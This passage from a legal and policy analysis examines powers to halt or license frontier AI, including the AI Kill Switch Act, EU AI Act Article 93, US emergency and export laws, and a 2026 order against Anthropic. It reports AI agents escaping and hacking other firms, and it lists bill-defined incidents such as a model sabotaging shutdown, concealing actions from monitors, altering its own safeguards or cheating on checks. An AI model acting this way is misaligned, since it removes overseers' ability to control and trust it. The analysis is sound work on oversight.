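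An order also needs an expiry date, so that the agency has to show again that the danger exists if it wants to extend the halt. Otherwise, the halt lasts until the company persuades the agency to lift it. For the developer to restart before the order expires, someone must decide what it has to fix and who will check the repair. Aviation regulators routinely make these decisions when they ground an aircraft, and the government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages after its June 2026 order. But Perez found no AI law that settles who may authorise a return to service.

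### What makes a stop power narrow

A narrow power covers limited targets and listed dangers, requires the least restrictive measure that works, and has a fixed duration. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders and make an order easier to defend in court.

The US government's response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows why a stop order needs more than one limit. The Department of the Interior ordered a halt to deepwater drilling for a fixed period of six months. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two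 drilling companies later went bankrupt.

A regulator can sometimes remove a danger without stopping the product. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their automatic steering feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The equivalent for AI might be to disable one capability, slow the model down or block a group of accounts. The Clean Air Act offers a precedent for limiting how long an order lasts, since the regulator's own emergency orders under it last at most sixty days.

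Perez proposes a similar power over the companies that run AI infrastructure, including cloud providers and the services that connect agents to their tools. An order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set the conditions for a restart. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

Each limit has a drawback. An order against one named model leaves a rival's equally dangerous model running. A list of dangers will omit something. Requiring officials to try a mild measure first can waste time if that measure fails, and they can only choose well among measures if they understand the system. The limits are probably worthwhile for most incidents, but their drawbacks are greatest in a fast and unfamiliar catastrophe, which is the case that advocates of stop powers worry about most.

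### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a stop-power bill on 23 July 2026. It came days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Perez considers the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

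The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would apply only to companies that meet two financial tests. The computing power used to develop the company's AI system must have cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also operate the system, or a product containing it, and offer it to others through an interface or a hosted service. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

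The revenue test fits frontier AI poorly. A laboratory could train an extremely capable model before selling anything, and the bill would not cover the laboratory until the year after its sales reached $500 million. If "such technology" means a particular model, then even an established company's newest model would be exempt at first, because it earned nothing the year before. A court might well read the phrase more broadly, and the department could close the gap when it revised the definitions.

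Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with milder steps, such as slowing the model, and weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is a long time in an emergency. California requires disclosure to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

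The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system behaves in a way that nobody intended, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights, in both cases without permission.

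Only the second item requires serious harm. The fourth is very broad, since a coding agent that cheats to make a customer's program pass its checks is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's list of dangers therefore doesn't limit officials very much. The main restraint on them would be the rule that the response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue the order, but would first have to determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the bill's text, a dangerous capability would not be enough to justify an order, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over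 systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Evidence of a credible risk would matter only for the graduated measures that the department might require companies to be able to take.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review, and report the incident to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

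Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger penalty would come to $7.3 billion over a year and is 20 times the $1 million a day in the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, but it could ask the Attorney General to go to court if it believed a violation was about to occur.

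The bill is strongest against models that a company already offers to customers from its own servers. It does not require approval before release, and it never mentions training. Its list of possible measures is not exhaustive, so an official might try to order a pause in training after an incident. However, the incident would have to involve a system that someone had already developed. A company might qualify because of its other products, but it is unclear whether the bill covers a model used only inside the company. A developer that only publishes model weights seems to fall outside the bill's basic definition.

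The most awkward omission is of events that happen during red-teaming or "other structured testing", which do not count as covered incidents. This makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report it every time they succeed. But a model may escape from a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model got out. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the test was still going on.

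An order under the bill would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for a restart. These are probably its clearest drafting faults, and Congress could fix both with a few sentences. Lieu said in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that he wanted the bill to pass that year. By October, when Perez finished his survey, the bill had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity but had not become law.

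### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Under *Article 93* (European Commission) of its AI Act, the Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" is misleading because, as Perez points out, a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

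The Commission would normally use its lesser powers before taking such a step. It can demand documents and information under *Article 91* (European Commission). Its AI Office can then evaluate the model under *Article 92* (European Commission), after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may do this if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers binding.

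Few of these steps are compulsory. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Like the rest of the article, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, the Commission could order a withdrawal without first evaluating the model, though it would presumably want evidence from an evaluation if the provider challenged the order in court.

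The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this remark as new in connection with actual incidents.

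By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The European Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December, which fits its description of technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice".

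Unlike the American bill, the European power lets the Commission act without waiting for an incident. But it covers less, because restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's place on the market and are poorly suited to stopping a training run or a model kept inside the company. Like the Kill Switch Act, Article 93 sets no maximum duration and no procedure for a restart.

### Stopping powers in other laws

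Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

Of the seven, only the European and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean ones provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. In the EU, the companies that use high-risk systems and the people who oversee those systems hold that power. The Act requires a "stop" button, but no public authority can press it. China's 2023 rules let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. The California law is much weaker. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering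 that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running everywhere else.

The figure of seven in forty understates how often the law provides for a stop. Thirteen of the other instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem, and eleven are voluntary standards, pledges or company policies that could not bind anyone. Nearly half of the remaining sixteen contain some kind of stop. Perez's criticism of their content is more persuasive, since none of the seven specifies how to coordinate a halt across several companies or when a system may resume.

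The policy frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances, but contain no plan for halting a model that is already running. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal activities with the model that did not meet stronger security controls, and continued development in isolated environments. A government order could impose the same kind of partial stop if officials knew about the model.

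### Is legal authority what is missing?

Perez's incident study, in which he found no stop in about 80 per cent of cases, is also relevant to whether new legal powers would help. He started with 1,480 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without access to each other's answers.

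The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. The most common cause was the company's own decision, with 76 cases, followed by agency orders with 58 and court orders with 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. Institutions were therefore responsible for most of the stops, while automatic technical stops, or "kill switches" in the strict sense, worked in only 32 cases.

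Perez judged that someone could have used an existing stop in 340 of the other 972 incidents. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but either legal authority (506 cases) or a technical means (126 cases) was missing. The table divides these cases by kind of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
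|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System did not act as an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acted as an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

If these results hold for frontier AI, the Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain the ability to shut systems down would matter more against dangerous agents than the stop order itself, though there are several reasons for caution.

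The 80 per cent figure partly reflects the data and the definition of a stop. A catalogue of harms will miss many cases in which someone quietly stopped a system in time. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. If a self-driving car crashed and the manufacturer then took the model off the road, the incident counted as "no stop", although a government order is usually meant to prevent the next crash.

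The coding was uncertain. In about 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez resolved the disagreements partly by judgement and partly by rules he had fixed in advance, which generally settled doubtful cases against his argument. When he re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five. The main finding depends on the distinction between legal and technical gaps, for which he has no measure of agreement.

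That finding depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that platforms mainly lacked a duty to remove them. They could equally be classed as a technical gap, on the ground that platforms lack a reliable way to detect them. Both language models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent.

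The deepfake rule barely affects the result for agents, but that result rests on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 in which the technical means were missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. In the whole collection, Perez found two cases of a system resisting a stop: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject despite its operator's first attempts to correct it. The case for making frontier developers build a reliable shutdown therefore depends more on laboratory experiments and on how agents work than on past incidents.

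## What existing law and the Constitution allow in the United States

Without a new statute, the president could make it harder for a company to train or release a particular model, and could sometimes temporarily stop it from doing so, but he almost certainly could not set up a licensing system. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, examined many laws that might support federal licensing of AI chips, training and release. It concluded that they did not authorize such a system, although several could support parts of one. The most useful were the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and export controls. Congress wrote all of them for other purposes, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court made it riskier to rely on broad readings of such laws.

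### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Only three of its seven original parts are still in force. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president cannot use the act to seize a data centre or a model.

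Title I of the Defense Production Act still gives the government two powers over private companies. The priorities power lets it require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. The allocations power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a government might create a rough licensing system this way. It could allot scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its safety conditions, or order developers that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models.

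Both measures target training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add that a generous reading of the act might let the president make cloud companies serve vetted customers first. They doubt that the act could stop a release. Chips may be scarce, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, so there is no limited supply to allocate.

The main legal difficulty is that the act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs, and Mark and Scher expect courts to hold a president to that purpose. The government has also barely used the allocations power since the Korean War. The Institute for Law & AI called the argument that the act covers production and not restriction "legally dubious", but it was assessing a much milder measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act's information-gathering power to make developers report on large training runs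 and safety tests. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, so its survival until then is weak evidence of whether judges would accept a halt.

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply its Claude models without contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made: to supply Claude on different contract terms, and to retrain it. The government could argue that the first involves the same product. Its case for the second would be weaker, because the act does not clearly let officials demand a product that a company does not make. Rozenshtein argues more generally that a demand becomes harder to defend the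 further it moves from priority access to existing products. An order to stop making or selling a product would be especially hard to defend on this reasoning, because it does not seek access to a product at all.

The act's less dramatic provision for voluntary agreements may be more useful. With the president's approval, companies can make such agreements for national defence and cite them as a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI says these agreements could be used to pause training or set a pace for larger training runs. That would remove one obstacle for the chief executives who said in September 2026 that they wanted to slow down together, though no company would have to join.

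The act also keeps expiring. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and as of August 2026 most of its powers were due to end on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of that autumn's stopgap legislation (2026) included another extension, probably to 11 December, the date it gave for neighbouring programmes. The stopgap law, signed in early September, funds the government until the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so in early December the powers were probably days from lapsing again. A pending House bill would renew them for five years but limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, extendable by up to 180 days (U.S. Congress).

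### IEEPA and other emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have mostly used the law for sanctions, such as a ban on diamonds from a rebel regime in Sierra Leone.

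This makes IEEPA a law about foreign access. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president could use it to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to do so before selling in the United States. The Biden administration relied on IEEPA when it proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model for cyberattacks.

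A sanctions law fits a domestic training run much less well, because if an American company loses control of its own model in its own data centre, the threat does not come from abroad. A president might point to foreign investors in the company, or to foreign spies who could steal the model, but he would still be using the law to regulate an American laboratory.

IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials". Whether weights fall under this exemption is an open question. If they do, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from publishing them.

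Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing to an off switch in existing law. In a declared emergency, it lets the president shut down any device that emits radio waves within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Read literally, this might cover many of the computers in a data centre. No president has used it, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks it unlikely that any will use it for AI. Lawfare considered in 2026 whether the president could require the vetting of models. It quickly dismissed both this law and IEEPA, which left the Defense Production Act as the main candidate.

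The president could also issue an executive order requiring AI companies with federal contracts to have their models reviewed before release, and courts are usually lenient about such conditions. A developer could avoid the review by giving up the contracts. The Federal Trade Commission could treat careless development as an unfair business practice and seek a settlement with safety conditions, but it would have to proceed company by company, and its experience is in consumer protection.

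### Export controls

Export controls have the best record of any existing power for acting quickly on AI. They restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods, software and knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. It has used these controls since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

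The bureau can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general rule. In August 2022 it used such a letter to bar Nvidia, with immediate effect, from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. This is the existing power closest to a targeted stop order.

These rules define "export" so broadly that showing software to a foreign national inside the United States can count. Foreigners work at American AI companies and use their products, so restricting foreign access can disrupt a company's entire business, as it did for Anthropic in June 2026.

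Export controls do not normally cover software that is available to the public without restrictions, so the government can control weights that a developer keeps secret but has much less power over published weights. The controls also do not forbid American staff to train a model on American chips for American users. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts what Americans may do to support certain foreign weapons and military programmes, and lawyers have suggested that releasing a model could sometimes count as support, although that would be a novel use of the rule.

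A developer would find it hard to challenge an export-control order on ordinary grounds, because the 2018 statute behind the controls exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies sue agencies. The developer could still argue that the order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. It would probably start with cases from the 1990s in which courts struck down export rules on encryption software as restraints on speech.

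### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on the law's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, that IEEPA's long list of presidential powers never mentions tariffs or duties, and that a power to regulate something does not ordinarily include a power to tax it.

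Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of the opinion in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, Congress must clearly grant any power of great economic or political importance, and courts will not read such a grant into vague words. Roberts considered how broad the claimed power was, how much money was at stake and whether any president had used the law this way in its half century. He rejected an exception for emergencies and did not accept that the effect of tariffs on foreign affairs was a reason to relax the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute settled the case.

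The doctrine therefore lacked a majority in this case, though a majority had applied it in earlier ones. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Court ruled that a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the whole country away from coal. The dissenters in the tariff case, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had joined such rulings, and Kavanaugh's dissent relied partly on an exception for foreign affairs. So a president who used an old law against an American developer at home could not count on their votes.

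The tariff ruling leaves room to argue that IEEPA permits a stop order. The majority called tariffs different "in kind, not degree" from the other powers in IEEPA because tariffs raise revenue. It said the law does authorise actions such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. A ban on foreign access to a model is a prohibition, so the president could cite the statute's text to support it. He would still have to show a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property.

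A general licensing system built on old laws would be much harder to defend in court. If the president rationed chips so that only approved developers could train frontier models, he would be claiming a very broad and unprecedented power over an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval rules for AI would trigger the major questions doctrine. An order against a single model would involve a smaller claim of power and might fall outside the doctrine, although a court could disagree if the model was one of the most valuable products in the country.

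In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though an agency can still try to persuade them.

### What Congress can delegate, and how the agency must use it

Congress could avoid most of these problems by passing a new statute. It cannot give its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can let an agency decide the details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide those decisions. Courts have applied this test leniently, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute under it since the 1930s.

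Clear wording is a bigger concern. Mark and Scher think that a statute need not list every measure, but that its text must make clear that the agency may restrict, say, the publication of weights. The AI Kill Switch Act looks weak on training by this standard, since a court might not read its open-ended list of measures as including a power to halt training runs. The Sanders bill explicitly requires permits for development. It would also give the head of the new department clear authority to define "advanced" AI, though a definition that covered ordinary software would be easy to challenge.

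A licensing agency would also have to turn the statute into general rules. A court can strike down a final rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. A compute threshold would be awkward to defend under this standard, because the agency would need to explain why the danger begins at a particular number of operations rather than half or twice as many. New training methods could undermine that explanation soon after the rule took effect.

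Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from public comment and White House review, because the full process could take longer than a generation of models lasts. An agency can already skip the comment period if it has good cause. One court accepted a claim of good cause for a 2003 rule on pilots who posed a security risk, even though the rule came more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another court rejected the claim for the mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agency that relied on urgency alone would put its whole licensing system at considerable risk.

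A stop order against one developer is usually not a general rule, so the agency can issue it without a comment period. But it halts something the company is already doing, and the Constitution requires due process before the government deprives anyone of property. That normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing before it loses a licence.

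They also think courts would make an exception for imminent danger. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food before its owner had a hearing, and a model that was attacking other companies' computers would probably justify similar haste. The exception would be harder to invoke for a model that had only scored badly on a test.

An applicant for a first licence has a weaker claim than a licence holder, because it does not yet have a right that the government could take away. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that the law state exactly when a developer acquires a right to proceed. They also suggest that licences expire unless renewed, so that approval does not create a permanent entitlement.

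### Permission before publication

Free speech is the largest constitutional problem for licensing. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model's weights or outputs count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model could be a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that its author, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish and discuss with other researchers. In the 1990s the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court held that source code, which people can read, is a form of speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code from object code, which gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

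Mark and Scher place weights closer to object code. A frontier model may contain trillions of numbers, and engineers don't use them to discuss ideas with each other. Training algorithms are different because people write and read them, and teach them in universities. On this view, the government has more freedom to restrict the release of a finished model than to restrict a paper explaining how to build one.

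Mark and Scher also compare approval rules with research classification, under which the government would declare certain AI findings secret. They argue that approval rules are easier to defend, even if releasing a model counts as protected speech, because the two schemes would be different kinds of prior restraint. The precedent for classification is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even outside the government, produced it. They expect courts to treat enforcement of a similar scheme for AI as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which the government lost.

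The main exception came in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Even this precedent would be of limited use for AI, because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and in 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government can now cite the hacking since carried out by OpenAI's escaped agents, but that incident does not show that publishing a particular research paper would cause a catastrophe.

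Approval rules would face an easier test. Courts call such a permit requirement an administrative prior restraint, and accept it if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal. These safeguards may be unnecessary if the requirement is unrelated to the content of the speech.

If courts treated the release of a model as protected speech, the safeguards would require the agency to prove its case for refusing a licence and to decide quickly, so the licence would start to resemble a stop power. Congress would do better to write a release licence that meets these requirements than to assume that weights are not speech.

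The first of several objections Mark and Scher discuss to their own argument is that a language model mostly acts by producing text, so a test of its conduct also tests what it writes. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon plainly concerns content, and courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the government would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Mark and Scher think it could succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to accept help with biological weapons as a danger more readily than a loss of control over AI.

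Another objection is that safety requirements may alter a model's speech on unrelated subjects, because training has poorly understood side effects. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure computer code became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Safety training can also increase political bias. A developer could therefore argue that a required fix forces its model to express different opinions. Mark and Scher reply that better training methods could reduce the side effects, but this is more a hope about future research than a legal answer. A law that only permitted or refused release would be less vulnerable to this objection than one that specified how developers must retrain their models.

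The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or AI output is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices were sceptical about how far this protection extends. Approval rules could be constitutional either way if the law contains the right safeguards, but Congress would have more freedom to design the rules if the courts decided that model weights are not speech.

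### How each instrument would hold up in court

Congressional authorization matters more to surviving a court challenge than the choice between licensing and stop orders. A stop order under a clear new statute would be much easier to defend than a licensing system improvised from the Defense Production Act. If Congress passed a good statute for each, the licensing system would probably be easier to challenge as a whole, and a stop order easier to challenge in an individual case.

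Developers could challenge a licensing system soon after the agency published its rules. They could object to the compute threshold, to a missing step in the rulemaking or to needing permission to publish at all. If they won, a court could set the rules aside for the entire industry. A judge might also suspend the rules while the case continued. But if the system survived, the agency's refusal of an individual licence would be fairly secure. A court that found a refusal flawed would normally send it back to the agency, and the developer would still have no licence in the meantime.

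A stop order is less open to legal challenge than a licensing system because it affects one company, and it raises fewer free-speech problems if it concerns a system's dangerous conduct. The company would more likely dispute the evidence, the lack of a hearing or the agency's authority to issue that particular order. It might also claim that officials had singled it out. The Supreme Court allows such a claim if the government treats one party differently from others in the same situation without a rational reason. In the leading case, an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. An AI agency could usually answer such a claim by documenting why one developer's model was more dangerous than another's.

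A judge can sometimes suspend a stop order within days by granting a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic received a formal order under the Defense Production Act, it would comply under protest and immediately ask for a restraining order. A company that wins a restraining order can immediately resume what it was doing, unlike an applicant for a licence.

The government can sometimes reverse the suspension just as fast. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* recounts that in the tariff litigation, a district court ruled for two small businesses, but the government appealed within days and the ruling was put on hold. Months later, the Supreme Court threw out that particular case because the businesses had sued in the wrong court. A developer could likewise have a good argument against a stop order and still be unable to operate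 its model for most of a year.

If a court wrongly suspends a stop order against a model on the developer's own servers, the mistake may be reversible, because the government can have the model switched off again if it wins on appeal. But if the developer publishes the weights while the order is suspended, they can't be recovered even if the government later wins. A judge would have to weigh that risk at the first hearing, probably before any independent expert had examined the model.

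## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the release controls around it

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, the clearest American example of a stop order against a frontier model. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that relied on voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

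Both measures grew out of an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos. In April the company announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to about fifty organisations, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Until then the administration had shown little interest in AI safety and, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), had spent its first year dismantling the Biden administration's work on it. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in early May the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Citing sources at the companies, Axios wrote that the laboratories saw a partnership with the government as a way "to avoid more draconian steps", which officials had not yet taken.

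### Executive Order 14,409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Neither version made government review compulsory. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added an explicit clause against a mandate. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

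Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the part that matters for frontier models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom it could work with officials to choose. The public release might be considerably later. Although the framework is voluntary, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early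 Government Access* (2026) advised clients to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits for both the development and release of models. The disclaimer limits only what the section itself authorises, which is narrower than a promise never to block a model. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export controls. A developer could not have enforced the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government. Perez concludes that the order supplied no legal basis for the directive of 12 June but did not prevent it.

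Just Security's commentary, written before the directive, argues that the order laid the groundwork for a compulsory system while disclaiming one. An agency can test hacking ability fairly objectively, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. Once the government has a benchmark and a threshold, it has solved the technical problem that makes compulsory review look unworkable, at least for cybersecurity, and making the review binding is a political choice. The commentary supports binding review because a voluntary framework cannot constrain a developer that is reckless, or one that cooperates at first and then changes its mind.

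The argument is persuasive about measuring hacking ability, but hacking is only one danger. The benchmark would not detect a model that helps with a biological weapon or deceives its developer. It also measures what a model can do but not whether the safeguards around it are good enough, which an agency needs to know when deciding on a release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about safeguards within days.

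### Why a ban on foreign users removed the models for everyone

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was the first model of its class released to the general public, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests, diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

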